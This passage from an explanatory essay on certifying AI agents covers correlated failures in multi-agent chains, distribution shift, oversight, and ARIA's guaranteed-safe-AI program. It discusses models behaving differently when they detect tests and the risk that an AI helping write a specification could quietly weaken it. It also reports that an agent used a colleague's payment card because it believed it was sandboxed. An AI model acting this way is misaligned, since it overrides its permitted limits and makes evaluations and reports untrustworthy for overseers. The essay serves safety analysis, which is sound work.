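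Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how strongly failures are related. They ran 18,000 missions in which one agent passed its work to another, on retail and financial tasks that ordinary code could score. The first agent always used the model mistral-small-24b, and the second agent varied:

| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both would fail if independent | Both failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
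| Same model | 39% | 37% | 15% | 36% |
| Smaller model from the same company | 39% | 51% | 20% | 38% |
| Model from another company | 38% | 37% | 14% | 33% |

When both agents were copies of one model, both failed in 90% of the missions in which at least one failed. The handoff could explain some of this, since a bad result from the first agent makes the second's task harder. But the agents also tended to fail together when they worked separately. Pairing different models reduced this tendency without removing it, and whether the models came from the same company made no consistent difference.

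Whether this correlation is good or bad depends on the design. If both agents have to succeed, as in this chain, assuming independence gives a cautious estimate. Multiplying their success rates gives 38%, while the measured rate was 60%. If the second agent is there to catch the first one's mistakes, the same assumption is dangerous, because it predicts that both will fail in 15% of missions, when they actually did in 36%.

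We can get a better guarantee than the sum gives by measuring how often pairs of components succeed together. Suppose three components each succeed in 60% of runs. These rates alone don't guarantee that all three ever succeed in the same run. But suppose we also know that each pair succeeds together in 46.5% of runs. The runs in which the first and second succeed, and those in which the first and third succeed, all fall within the 60% in which the first succeeds. The two sets must therefore overlap, and all three components succeed in at least 46.5 + 46.5 − 60 = 33% of runs.

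Bhardwaj and colleagues generalize this calculation with linear programming, which finds the lowest success rate consistent with the measurements. They prove that no better guarantee is possible from the same information. On 717 missions with four agents, they could certify a success rate of at least 24.6% from individual and pair rates, and 41.2% after adding the rates for groups of three. All four agents succeeded in 53.3% of these missions. If engineers can run the whole system, they can get a higher guarantee by counting its successes directly, which here would certify about 50%.

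Fitting a standard statistical model of how failures are related is a shortcut that can overstate the joint success rate. In the three-component example, such a model can estimate 39% when the true rate is 33%, because both are consistent with the same individual and pair rates. More data makes the problem worse, since the margin of error shrinks around the wrong number. In simulations, the lower limit, which is meant to fall below the true rate, did so in 72 of 200 trials with 250 missions and in only 2 of 200 with 2,000 missions.

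### The same component with different inputs

A component's measured failure rate depends on the inputs in the test. Suppose the support agent misstates the policy in 0.5% of short conversations and 10% of long ones. If 5% of the test conversations are long, its overall failure rate is about 1%. The shop then adds another AI agent that writes on behalf of customers and asks many follow-up questions, so 60% of conversations are long. The support agent's failure rate rises to 6.2%, even though it hasn't changed, and the 6% total for the three contracts no longer holds.

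The experiments by Bhardwaj and colleagues show a large effect of this kind. As the second agent in the chain, mistral-small-24b failed in 37% of missions when the first agent was a copy of itself, and in 6% of missions from the same generators when the first agent was the stronger model grok-4.5. The new inputs lowered the failure rate here, but replacing the strong first agent with a cheaper one would raise it. The paper therefore limits each certificate to the kinds of missions, model versions and arrangement of agents that were tested.

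A contract for a temperature sensor can handle this problem by assuming, for example, that the air is between 0 and 40°C. Another component's contract can then guarantee that assumption. An AI agent's contract would need an assumption like "the messages resemble those in our tests", which is much harder to express as a proposition about the signals on a port, so we usually can't derive it from the other contracts. We can instead test the agent inside the complete system and repeat the tests when another part changes, but this loses some of the benefit of compositional analysis.

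### A model that suspects a test

Tests also mislead if a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Suppose the shop runs 3,000 test conversations without a failure. Normally this would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. But if the model detects that 90% of the conversations are tests and is less likely to fail in those, only the other 300 show how it behaves when it doesn't detect a test, and they support a limit of about 1%. If it detects all of them, the tests give no limit for real conversations, and the shop may not know how many the model detected.

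An agent can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. In the ticket-buying task described earlier, Claude Mythos 5 used a colleague's payment card because it believed it was in a sandbox. So a tester can't assume that the real failure rate is always higher, or always lower, than the measured one.

According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on people's ability to audit models before deployment, monitor them during use and investigate incidents afterward. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) draws on 25 interviews with experts to examine how all three could become harder. Monitoring during use checks the agent under real conditions, which a test may not reproduce, but it finds a failure only after the agent has acted, unless the monitor can also block actions.

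A program that holds large refunds does not have this problem, because its contract covers every request, whatever the model believes about its situation. This is a good reason to enforce as much as possible from outside the model and rely on tests only for the rest.

### World model, specification and verifier

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a general approach called "guaranteed safe AI", which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model. If an AI controlled the thermostat from the first example, the promises about the room and furnace would be the world model, and the lower limit of 18.4°C would be the specification.

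The scheme resembles the composition rule in temporal type theory. The world model corresponds to the other components' contracts, and the specification corresponds to the outer contract. But the scheme also allows probabilities. Ammann gives the example of a limit on the probability of a harmful outcome relative to its probability if the AI did nothing.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to put such ideas into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59 million funding program whose theorists develop languages for world models, specifications and proof certificates. The original plan, from early 2024, was to demonstrate AI doing safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies such guarantees.

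Ammann, who directs the program, says the plan changed because AI progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely. ARIA canceled the machine-learning part and moved its £18 million to tools that AI agents can use to produce verified software and models. The first applications are in cybersecurity, and the program is due to end in 2027.

This change makes the problem easier because a program written by an AI is a fixed object, which people can verify without predicting how the AI will behave in other situations. Verifying the AI's own conduct is still difficult. At least one of the theory projects, led by Alessandro Abate at Oxford, is about formally certifying AI agents in the world.

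### The categorical theory that ARIA chose

ARIA lists 22 theory projects, many of which use category theory. The mathematician John Baez reports in his blog post *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (Azimuth, 2025) that all but a few teams had been cut off from the main project, though they could continue their own research. The main project kept the double operadic theory of systems (DOTS). A group including David Jaz Myers, Sophie Libkind and Matteo Capucci was due to write a 300-page account of the whole setup by September 2026.

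*Towards a double operadic theory of systems* (Libkind and Myers, 2025) specifies what any theory of systems has to provide, without choosing one definition of a system. The requirements include interfaces, ways to connect them, and a rule for composing the connected systems. Such a theory must also have maps between systems, for example from a detailed model to a simplified one. It is "double" because connecting systems and comparing them are separate operations that have to be compatible. For instance, if we simplify each component and then connect the simplified versions, the result must be a simplification of the original system.

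Temporal type theory did not become the program's logic, and Ammann doesn't mention it, but the earlier work on sheaves had an influence. One construction in DOTS covers systems that share variables, as in Willems' behavioral approach. Libkind and Myers credit Schultz, Spivak and Vasilakopoulou with proposing it. The construction needs only a category with pullbacks, which every topos has, so it applies to sheaves on time intervals. ARIA also funded work on safe states and Moore machines by Capucci and Myers, who follow the DOTS approach.

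### A proof about the wrong world

One objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the world model may be wrong. If someone leaves a window open and the room loses 1.2°C per minute, the furnace can't keep up and the temperature falls below 18.4°C, even though the proof is correct. ARIA's theorists aim for models that allow every possibility the real system has and more, so that a guarantee for the model also holds for the system. Ammann also proposes monitors that compare incoming observations with the model, and a backup controller that can take over. A monitor could detect the unusual heat loss, but the room might still get too cold before anyone closes the window.

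Another objection is that people may specify the wrong thing. Ammann agrees that as proofs become easier to produce, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions. The program therefore plans to build tools that show people edge cases and hidden assumptions, and it studies how the people affected could help decide which risks are acceptable. These tools can reveal that a specification permits something unwanted, but they can't show that people have found every such problem.

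Critics can also point out that the effort of proof has historically grown quickly with a system's size, and that the verified components Ammann cites as successes were small. One of them, the operating system core seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Ammann expects AI to make larger proofs practical, and AI systems already write long proofs that a computer can check. Nobody has to trust the AI's proof, because the checker rejects false steps. But if the AI also helps write the specification, it could weaken a requirement without people noticing, and the checker would accept a correct proof of the weaker version.
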